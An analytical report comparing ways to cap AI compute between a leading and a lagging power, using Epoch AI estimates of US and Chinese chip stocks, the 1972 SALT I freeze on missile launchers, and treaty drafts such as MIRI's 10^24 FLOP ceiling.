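# Setting AI compute limits between unequal powers: freezes, common ceilings, fixed ratios, room to grow and capability thresholds

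## The compute balance in 2026 and five ways to limit it

AI compute is the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It comes from thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers. The United States has far more of it than any other country, and China is a distant second. If the two governments agreed to limit AI, they would probably do it by limiting compute, and they would need a rule for setting each side's limit. The choice of rule matters because their shares are so unequal. A rule that requires nothing of one side can force the other to shut down half its data centers.

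No agreement limits AI compute today. A comparison of the possible rules therefore has to rest on proposals and on precedents from other fields.

### Why compute is the usual target

An AI chip does arithmetic very fast. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The American firm Nvidia designs about half of the AI chips sold. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest.

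Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 costs $3.4 billion, not including the building. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it roughly double that, so 100,000 of them need about 200 megawatts, enough for a power company to notice.

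TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make their finest features. Huawei is the main exception, with a separate manufacturing chain, though Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

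The other ingredients of AI can't be counted in the same way. An engineer can carry an algorithm across a border in her head, and a dataset is easy to copy. Governments also have some experience regulating compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose legal obligations on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute.

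Chips are only relatively easy to count, though. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China despite the export controls, and estimates of the number differ by a factor of more than five.

### Training runs, stocks and production

A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Its size in total FLOP is the number of chips times the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the number of seconds it lasts. For example, 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, running at 40% of peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Once the run ends, the chips can be used for other work, and the model can be copied and run anywhere.

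A national stock is all the AI computing capacity that counts as one country's on a given date. Because chips differ enormously, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world stock was around 20 million H100-equivalents at about the turn of the year.

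The training run above uses only half a percent of the world's stock of AI compute for three months. Even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and service to users. A limit on training runs would therefore restrict quite different activities from a limit on stocks, and a country could comply with a tight limit on one while being barely affected by a limit on the other.

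Chip production is the new capacity that a country makes or acquires in a period, whereas the stock is the total it holds at a given time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a tenth of the capacity the whole world owned at the start of the year.

Josh You reports for Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year covers growth since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. The total stock of compute has grown at a similar rate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 2.6-fold in a year.

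At this growth rate of 2.6 times a year, about 62% of the world's AI compute (1 − 1/2.6) is less than a year old. Any rule that starts from a baseline, meaning a declared level on a declared date, therefore depends heavily on the date. Moving the date by nine months doubles or halves everyone's starting level.

### The balance between the United States and China

Since 2022, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes for itself. These figures come from an Epoch AI database, released on October 27, 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production data. The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade records cover most of them when they are exported.

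*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on the same release from the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%, and China's share of the world's AI chips, by simple count, at 18%. The article wrongly places Epoch AI inside the University of Washington, so these two figures deserve a little less weight than the 72% and the 10%, but they are consistent with the other figures. If 78% is right, the American share of new compute is even larger than its share of the accumulated stock, and the American lead was still widening in mid-2026.

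On a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares come to about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. It describes this as roughly a third of China's total, which gives some independent support for the 2 million figure. The remaining 18% or so of the world's compute is in other countries, which a two-party agreement would not bind.

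Individual data centers are similarly unequal. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement over China's share comes from the choice of unit. China has 18% of chips but only 10% of compute, because so many of its chips are weak. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a model it made for the Chinese market to comply with export controls, in the first quarter of 2024. Together they were equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, or 0.15 H100s each. Huawei's Ascend 910B was equivalent to about 0.35. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to estimate shares in gigawatts of electrical power, and puts China's at around 11%.

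The H100-equivalent also has a weakness: it is based on chips' specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. By Li's measure, which accounts for both, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two governments could therefore sign a limit in H100-equivalents and still disagree about which of them had more useful computing capacity.

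Incomplete coverage is another problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the supercomputers in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covers only known machines, so it misses any that their owners keep secret. Federal Reserve staff (2026) say their Chinese figures include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

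Smuggling also makes China's share of world compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. If China's total is 2 million using the median smuggling estimate, it is about 1.6 million using the low estimate and about 2.9 million using the high one. With a world stock of 20 million, China's share could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 15%, before accounting for any other uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. Trade statistics provide some of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

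The estimates also have smaller problems. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales mostly span a factor of two. Its sales data cover only five designers, count chips on delivery even if they sit unused for months until a building is ready, and don't subtract retired chips. Its ownership data don't name an owner for a significant minority of compute. They also track who owns chips rather than who uses them, which matters where firms rent compute abroad.

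Negotiators can be more confident of the American share, which is between 72% and 78% in all of these counts, than of China's. Because China's share is smaller, an error of a few points in it changes the ratio a great deal: 72 to 10 is about seven to one, while 75 to 15 is five to one. China is best placed to settle the question, but it has no obvious reason to publish the answer before it knows which rule the figure will be used in.

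### Five rules in symbols

*L* is the leader's stock on the baseline date and *l* is the laggard's. *M* is the leader's limit and *m* is the laggard's. A side's headroom is its limit minus its stock, *M* − *L* for the leader and *m* − *l* for the laggard. A side with negative headroom has to cut its stock.

- A freeze sets *M* = *L* and *m* = *l*. Each side keeps what it has.
- A common ceiling sets *M* = *m* = *C*, one number for both.
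- A fixed ratio sets *m* = *rM*, with *r* a constant between 0 and 1. The ratio alone does not say how much compute anyone may have, so the parties must also agree on *M*.
- Extra room for the weaker side sets *M* = *L* and *m* = *l* + *h*, where *h* is a growth allowance that only the laggard gets.
- A capability threshold leaves *M* and *m* undefined. It forbids both sides to build, or perhaps to release, a model that can do certain things, however much or little compute the model took.

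For the last rule, let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, with *A* = 1 on the baseline date. A training run of *F* FLOP has an effective compute of *A* × *F*. If models tend to cross the threshold at an effective compute of *E*, the actual compute needed is *E*/*A*, which falls as methods improve.

In this example, a leader has 75 units and a laggard has 10. These numbers are hypothetical but close to the real shares of 72% and 10%. One unit can stand for 1% of the world stock at the baseline, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The values of *C*, *r* and *h* in the table are also illustrative.

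| Rule | Limits (leader / laggard) | Who must cut | Who may grow | Gap if both fill their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 75 / 10 | Nobody | Nobody | 65 (7.5 to 1) |
| Common ceiling, *C* = 75 | 75 / 75 | Nobody | Laggard, by 65 | None |
| Common ceiling, *C* = 40 | 40 / 40 | Leader, by 35 | Laggard, by 30 | None |
| Fixed ratio, *M* = 75, *r* = 0.4 | 75 / 30 | Nobody | Laggard, by 20 | 45 (2.5 to 1) |
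| Extra room, *h* = 15 | 75 / 25 | Nobody | Laggard, by 15 | 50 (3 to 1) |
| Capability threshold | None on compute | Nobody | Both | No limit on the compute gap |

A freeze requires no cuts, but both sides give up expected growth. If both stocks kept growing 2.6-fold a year with no agreement, they would reach 195 and 26 after twelve months, and the gap would widen from 65 to 169. A freeze therefore takes 120 units of expected growth from the leader and 16 from the laggard. It favors the laggard if one cares about the difference, because it prevents a much wider gap, but favors the leader if one cares about the ratio, because it makes the leader's advantage permanent.

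The last column also shows only what a rule permits, and a laggard with a limit of 75 still has to obtain the chips. Growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need about 2.2 years to go from 10 to 75, and a country under export controls may well grow more slowly than the world does. For most of that time, a common ceiling of 75 would look to the laggard much like a freeze on its rival alone.

In a single year, all four numerical rules can be expressed as ratios, because any pair of limits has one. The freeze in the table is a ratio of 0.13, the common ceiling is a ratio of 1, and the extra-room rule happens to be a ratio of one third. The rules give different results when the parties renegotiate the level. Suppose they later raise the leader's limit to 150. Under a fixed ratio of 0.4, the laggard's limit rises automatically to 60, and the gap, which is always (1 − *r*) × *M*, doubles from 45 to 90.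 Under a common ceiling, the laggard's limit also rises to 150. Under the extra-room rule, it stays at 25 until the parties negotiate a new allowance.

Under a capability threshold, the leader's advantage is the time it would save in training a forbidden model. If that model would take 60 unit-months of compute, for instance 20 units running for three months, the leader could train it in a little over three weeks using all its compute, while the laggard would need six months. (This ignores the difficulty of spreading one run over so many chips.) Both must stop at the same point, but if the agreement collapses, the leader gets past it first. When *A* doubles, both times halve.

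Better methods also weaken the numerical limits. If *A* doubles and both sides have the new methods, compute frozen at 75 and 10 yields what 150 and 20 would have yielded on the baseline date.

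## The case for freezing both sides where they are

Of the four numerical rules, a freeze leaves negotiators the least to decide. They don't have to pick a ceiling, a ratio or an allowance, because each side's limit is whatever it already has. Neither side has to scrap any chips, which matters most to the leader. In the 75-to-10 example, a common ceiling of 40 would force the leader to shut down nearly half of its capacity, and the companies that paid for those chips would fight that.

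A strict freeze also avoids having to convert between different kinds of chips. A common ceiling works only if both governments agree how many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia or Google chip, and the H100-equivalent is an unreliable measure. Under a freeze, inspectors compare each side's machines with that side's own earlier inventory, so it doesn't matter whether 100,000 Ascend chips equal 35,000 H100s or 25,000, at least until one side wants to replace old chips with new ones.

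Present holdings are also an obvious point for two bargainers to agree on. If the leader offers a ratio of 0.2, the laggard can ask for 0.3, and there is no particular reason to choose either number. Because a freeze leaves so little to negotiate, it can start early, as a stopgap while the two governments work on a rule they could accept for longer.

### Freezing chips, buildings or training runs

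People who propose a freeze can mean different things. A freeze on holdings caps the national stock of AI chips, so a country can add new chips only as it removes old ones. This requires counting every AI chip in each country, including smuggled chips that their owners would rather not declare.

A freeze can also apply to the construction of new data centers. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes something close to this, a limit on how many gigawatts of data centers the United States and China add. Inspections would follow the model of the nuclear non-proliferation system. Governments would declare their large sites, and inspectors would visit them and keep accounts of the chips. Satellites can see a gigawatt data center and the heat it gives off, so it is easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant. But a gigawatt powers about half a million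 current chips, so a country could add many sites of 400,000 chips, each below a gigawatt, without declaring any of them.

A freeze on new training runs, usually called a pause, forbids developers to train more powerful models but does not restrict chips or buildings. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A pause would apply from the first day, whereas a commentary in the South China Morning Post proposed a treaty that would restrict development only once models came close to posing global threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called only for a slower rate of improvement. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has not agreed on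 what "pacing" would restrict, which could be capabilities, the allocation of compute, or the split between serving current models and developing new ones.

A pause has the shortest breakout time, which is how long a side that abandons the agreement needs to gain a dangerous advantage. Chip stockpiles keep growing during a pause, so after twelve months the leader's 75 units would have become 195, and it could immediately start a very large training run. A side that broke a freeze on holdings would first have to obtain chips, and one that broke a construction freeze would first have to put up buildings.

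A pause is probably the best option for the leading power, because it lets that power's compute advantage keep growing, while a freeze on holdings does not. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can accept a slowdown because its main advantage is having roughly nine times as much compute as China, which matters more than a research lead of a few months.

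### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Governments have frozen an unequal balance before. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. On May 26, 1972, they produced a treaty limiting missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, often called SALT I. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the launchers on their submarines. The State Department (1972) gave President Nixon these figures:

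| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

At the starting levels, the Soviet total was 2,358 launchers and the American total was 1,710. A side could exceed its starting level at sea only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, so the Soviet Union could modernize its force but hardly enlarge it. Both sides could finish ICBM launchers already under construction, which helped only the Soviet Union because the United States was not building any.

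The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text of the 1972 agreement, along with an official narrative that describes it as "essentially a holding action". Article VII committed both sides to keep negotiating and provided that the terms would not prejudice those of later agreements. A critic whose testimony the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprinted called the administration's case "basically promissory" because it held that the agreements, whatever their defects, would lead to better ones.

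*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, explains why Washington accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978 even at full speed. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. A freeze would interrupt the Soviet programs without stopping anything the United States was about to build. The notes advise comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, rather than with an ideal agreement.

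The freeze also left out bombers and warheads, in which the United States was ahead. It had about 450 B-52 bombers to some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. It was also fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target (MIRVs), which would raise its Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. The White House was also under domestic pressure to reach a settlement, amid opposition to the Vietnam War and doubtful support in Congress for defense spending, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

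To make the numbers look fair, Moscow added nine British and French submarines to the 41 American ones, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, though Washington refused to acknowledge that those boats were relevant.

The briefing notes are advocacy, and they concede that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway. In that case the freeze achieved less than it seemed to. Moscow, meanwhile, suspected a trick. In February 1972 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that it would be hard to explain at home why a freeze was not just a way to stop an active Soviet program while the Americans prepared to build a new submarine. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records his complaint that the American program seemed timed to start just after the freeze expired. His complaint had some basis, since Kissinger's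 office counted it as an advantage that the new submarine would be ready to deploy at the end of the five years.

The comparison with AI is weak in one important respect. In 1972 the side with more launchers was also building more, and the side with fewer had advantages elsewhere. Today the United States has more compute and is adding more, so a freeze would stop American projects already under way. If China has a compensating advantage, it is in putting AI to use. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to lead in applications such as manufacturing, robots and drones, which a compute freeze would not restrict.

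### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, objected to the unequal numbers. The administration answered that American technology made up for them. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, in the words of a *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). Kissinger's office had expected this criticism. The Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs, but under a freeze the United States could not catch up in launchers.

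Jackson's amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on September 11, 1972, as Michael Krepon recounts in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The administration backed it, even as the Pentagon recommended "technological superiority" to make up for the American shortfall in launchers.

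The amendment was only a request, but it became the standard for the next round of talks. The two governments agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974 and wrote equal ceilings into the SALT II treaty of 1979. Still, a critic in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) complained that the treaty fell short of Jackson's standard.

Moving from an unequal freeze to equality can also require whoever is ahead to give up a lot. In 1974 Senator Henry Jackson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both cut to 1,760 launchers. Kissinger called this one-sided in a memorandum that accompanied the *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, because Moscow would have to give up more than twice as many launchers as Washington. If China accepted a freeze with the United States at 75 units and itself at 10, then demanded equality, either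 the United States would have to make deep cuts or China would have to add 65 units.

### The rush before the baseline date

A freeze turns whatever a side holds on one day into its limit, so each side gains by holding more on that day. Suppose the two governments announce that they will freeze stocks on a date a few months off. With ordinary growth left out, a rush to buy chips has these effects:

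| Who rushes | Frozen stocks (leader / laggard) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75 / 10 | 65 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Leader, by 15 units | 90 / 10 | 80 | 9 to 1 |
| Laggard, by 5 units | 75 / 15 | 60 | 5 to 1 |
| Both | 90 / 15 | 75 | 6 to 1 |

Each side gains by rushing to build more compute before a freeze takes effect, whatever the other side does. If both rush, the side that is behind can complain that the gap has widened, and the side that is ahead can complain that the ratio has narrowed. The freeze also holds total compute at 105 units instead of the intended 85.

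The leader could rush its purchases more easily than the laggard. At 2.6-fold growth a year, 15 units is only about ten weeks of the leader's normal purchases. The laggard's 5 units is about five months' worth, or a million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. There is precedent for buying ahead of a deadline, since Astral Codex Ten notes that Chinese developers have relied partly on American chips stockpiled before the export controls.

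The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers as of July 1, 1972, five weeks after it was signed. To close that gap, the two sides agreed to observe the terms from the day they signed. An AI agreement could do the same, but it could not safely copy the exemption for launchers already under construction. If each side could still install the chips it expected to add over the next year, the leader's limit would be 195 instead of 75.

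A retroactive date removes the motive to rush, since compute bought after that date doesn't raise a side's limit. One natural choice would be September 26, 2026, when *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to talk. At 2.6-fold annual growth, both stocks would have grown by about 20% by early December, so a freeze agreed then and backdated to September would require each side to switch off a sixth of its compute. Backdating by a full year would idle 62%. Backdating therefore gives up the main attraction of a freeze, which is that nobody has to scrap anything.

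Averaging over several years has the same defect in a field that grows this fast. At the same growth rate, the leader's last three year-end stocks would be about 11, 29 and 75, which average 38. Rushing to add 15 units in the final year would raise the average by only 5, but a limit set at the average would force the leader to switch off about half of its compute. The parties could instead average each side's share of the total and apply those shares to the present total. That would avoid most of the cuts, but it would be closer to a negotiated ratio than to a freeze.

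The best remedy may be surprise, with the governments signing and freezing on the same day and taking inventories afterwards. But then each side would gain by claiming more than it has. On May 25, 1972, the day before the signing, the negotiators in Moscow were still arguing about how many submarines the Soviet Union had. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger puts the number of modern ones at 41 to 43. The Soviet negotiator, Leonid Smirnov, claims 48 with 16 launchers each, for a total of 768 launchers.

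The two governments settled on a baseline of 740 launchers, which covered every nuclear-powered submarine. About 70 launchers on old diesel submarines stayed outside the count unless they received modern missiles. The baseline mattered because the Soviet Union had to start retiring old launchers only when it passed that number. If two governments could disagree by five or more submarines, governments today could easily disagree about how many chips China has, since estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

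### Whether a short freeze is worse for the laggard than a race

The laggard's main objection is that a freeze would keep it behind permanently. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it in second place for good. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who already see American calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead.

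But an open race may leave the laggard further behind. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 10 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and 31 times as much without smuggling. If the leader grows from 75 to 195 in a year while the laggard adds a tenth as much, the ratio rises from 7.5 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If the laggard adds only a thirty-first as much, the ratio rises to 14 to 1. A one-year freeze at 7.5 to 1 is better for the laggard than either outcome, for much the same reason that Washington accepted fewer launchers in 1972.

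This depends on export controls. If Washington let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much compute as China under the same projection. China would then go from 10 to 70 in a year, the ratio would fall below 3 to 1, and a freeze would be a bad deal for China. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten to restrict trade, which would make refusing a deal worse for China.

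The length of the freeze matters as much. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. A freeze of a year or two would do little to set back that effort if China could keep building chip factories, but a ten-year freeze could prevent it from using them. Temporary agreements also tend to outlast their terms. The Interim Agreement's five-year term ended in 1977, two years before the governments signed SALT II.

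If all limits lapsed on a fixed date unless both sides renewed them, the laggard would have some protection. But the leader could prepare for that date by ordering chips and getting buildings ready in advance. Dobrynin complained about this kind of preparation in 1972.

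## The case for one ceiling for both sides

A freeze of any length requires the laggard to sign a document that sets its limit below its rival's. A common ceiling avoids this by applying one number, *C*, to both governments. Depending on *C*, equal limits can let both sides grow, make the leader shrink while the laggard grows, or make both shrink.

### Ceilings of 100, 40 and 5

| Ceiling | Leader, starting at 75 | Laggard, starting at 10 | Capacity forgone after one year (leader / laggard) |
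|---|---|---|---|
| 100, above both | May add 25 | May add 90 | 95 / 0 |
| 40, between them | Must cut 35 | May add 30 | 155 / 0 |
| 5, below both | Must cut 70 | Must cut 5 | 190 / 21 |

The last column compares each ceiling with the 195 and 26 units the two sides would hold after a year of unrestricted 2.6-fold growth.

With a ceiling of 100, the leader would reach the limit in less than four months at that growth rate, and the laggard in almost two and a half years. The gap would widen from 65 units to about 87 by the time the leader reached the ceiling, then close if the laggard could get the chips.

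With a ceiling of 40, the leader has to switch off about 7 million H100-equivalents, while the laggard can build as much as it otherwise would for nearly a year and a half. This gives the laggard a reason to ask for the lowest ceiling that still allows everything it could build anyway, because a lower ceiling takes more from the leader. For a one-year agreement, that ceiling is 26, which would make the leader cut 49 units without requiring the laggard to forgo any.

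Only the ceiling of 5 restricts the laggard in the first year. It is also less strict than it looks, because five units are about a million H100-equivalents, which can perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak. Anyone who fears what a developer could train with a thousandth of that compute will want a different kind of limit, and the main published drafts apply their common ceiling to each training run instead of to national stocks.

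### Why the number might be the same for everyone

The best argument for a common ceiling on training runs is that if a run of a certain size could produce a model nobody can control, it is as dangerous in Shanghai as in Texas. A government that accepts this has no safety reason to ask for a higher limit than its rival's, and has good reason to hold other countries to the same limit. A third country could also join without negotiating its own limit, which matters because nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China.

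Under a common ceiling, the limit doesn't depend on what each side holds, so neither side gains by rushing to buy chips before the baseline date or by claiming chips it doesn't have. But if the ceiling is on stocks, a side above it would gain by hiding chips, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared machines. A ceiling on stocks also brings back the problem of deciding how many Huawei chips count as one Nvidia chip, which a strict freeze avoids.

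### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty that would hold off its development, possibly for decades. It has four main numbers:

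| Applies to | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited above this |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited above this |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Above this, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing, on site |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Above this, the chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

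These levels are very low. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the draft from May 2026, cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ceiling is therefore below training runs that companies in both countries have already completed.

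Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit so low. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also want a margin for better methods, which by their figures cut the FLOP needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

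The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. Many developers have released the weights of large models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can stop people from using them to build much more capable models.

The cluster size follows from the limits on runs. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could do a small run unnoticed, but a prohibited one would take too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone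 Dies*, describes 16 chips as twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and chips. A compute limit alone would not restrict this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many of a set of past innovations developers could have made under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

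The two countries would also have equal control over the limits. In the earlier version, a 15-member council made most decisions by majority vote. The November 2025 draft has an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. China, with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, would have half the votes on any change to the limits. Each country's inspectors could also block any run above 10^22 FLOP in the other country.

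### Other drafts and other levels

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed the same upper limit, a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. It also proposed a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety regulations. Both thresholds would apply to civilian and military work in every state that signed. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits, expecting to lower them, and would work on sharing the benefits of safe AI.

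Miotti's 2023 treaty is harsher than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it would ban possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running the models they already have. Under Miotti's treaty, any country with a GPT-4 would have to give it up, so a leader would lose its existing models as well as the chance to train better ones. Miotti also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves unclear how to count training in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI chips mostly use. MIRI's draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

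The limits in later proposals are further apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four set no compute limit because they deal mainly with verification. The other four, all from 2025, are MIRI's draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table below shows how long a secret site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak, would take to complete a prohibited run.

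| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Time for a secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | 3 days |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 days |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | None given | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |

The highest of the strict limits is a thousand times the lowest, and Miotti has proposed both. The level determines who has to give something up. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a limit of 10^25 would have allowed R1 and prohibited GPT-4, while a limit of 10^24 would have prohibited both.

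*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose capping computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively, the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If the lower cap applies to each training cluster, it matters more than the cap on total FLOP, because a cluster that size would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The secret site in the table has 10,000 chips because that is roughly the smallest site that outsiders can expect to find. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and looks from outside like any other air-conditioned building. Even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips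 may escape notice if their owners try to hide them.

A lower limit therefore keeps models less dangerous but is easier to break in secret. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 within a week. The same site would pose little threat to a ceiling of 10^27, though a hidden site of 100,000 chips could exceed even that in under ten months. A limit as low as MIRI's needs extensive verification, so Scher and colleagues propose gathering nearly all chips into monitored facilities within 120 days and tracking every new chip from the factory.

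### Equal runs and unequal stocks

A common ceiling on training runs would not equalize the two countries' stocks of chips. Under MIRI's draft, existing chips stay in use and factories keep making new ones, so the United States would still have about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Both have enough chips for training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and most of the rest would go to running models that both sides are allowed to keep. With 75 units of compute against 10, the leader could run seven and a half times as many copies of the same model. That would be a large advantage in writing software, analyzing intelligence or controlling drones, and the treaty would not reduce it.

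The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit in 1974. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, barred both countries from conducting any underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons. It did not restrict how many warheads either could own.

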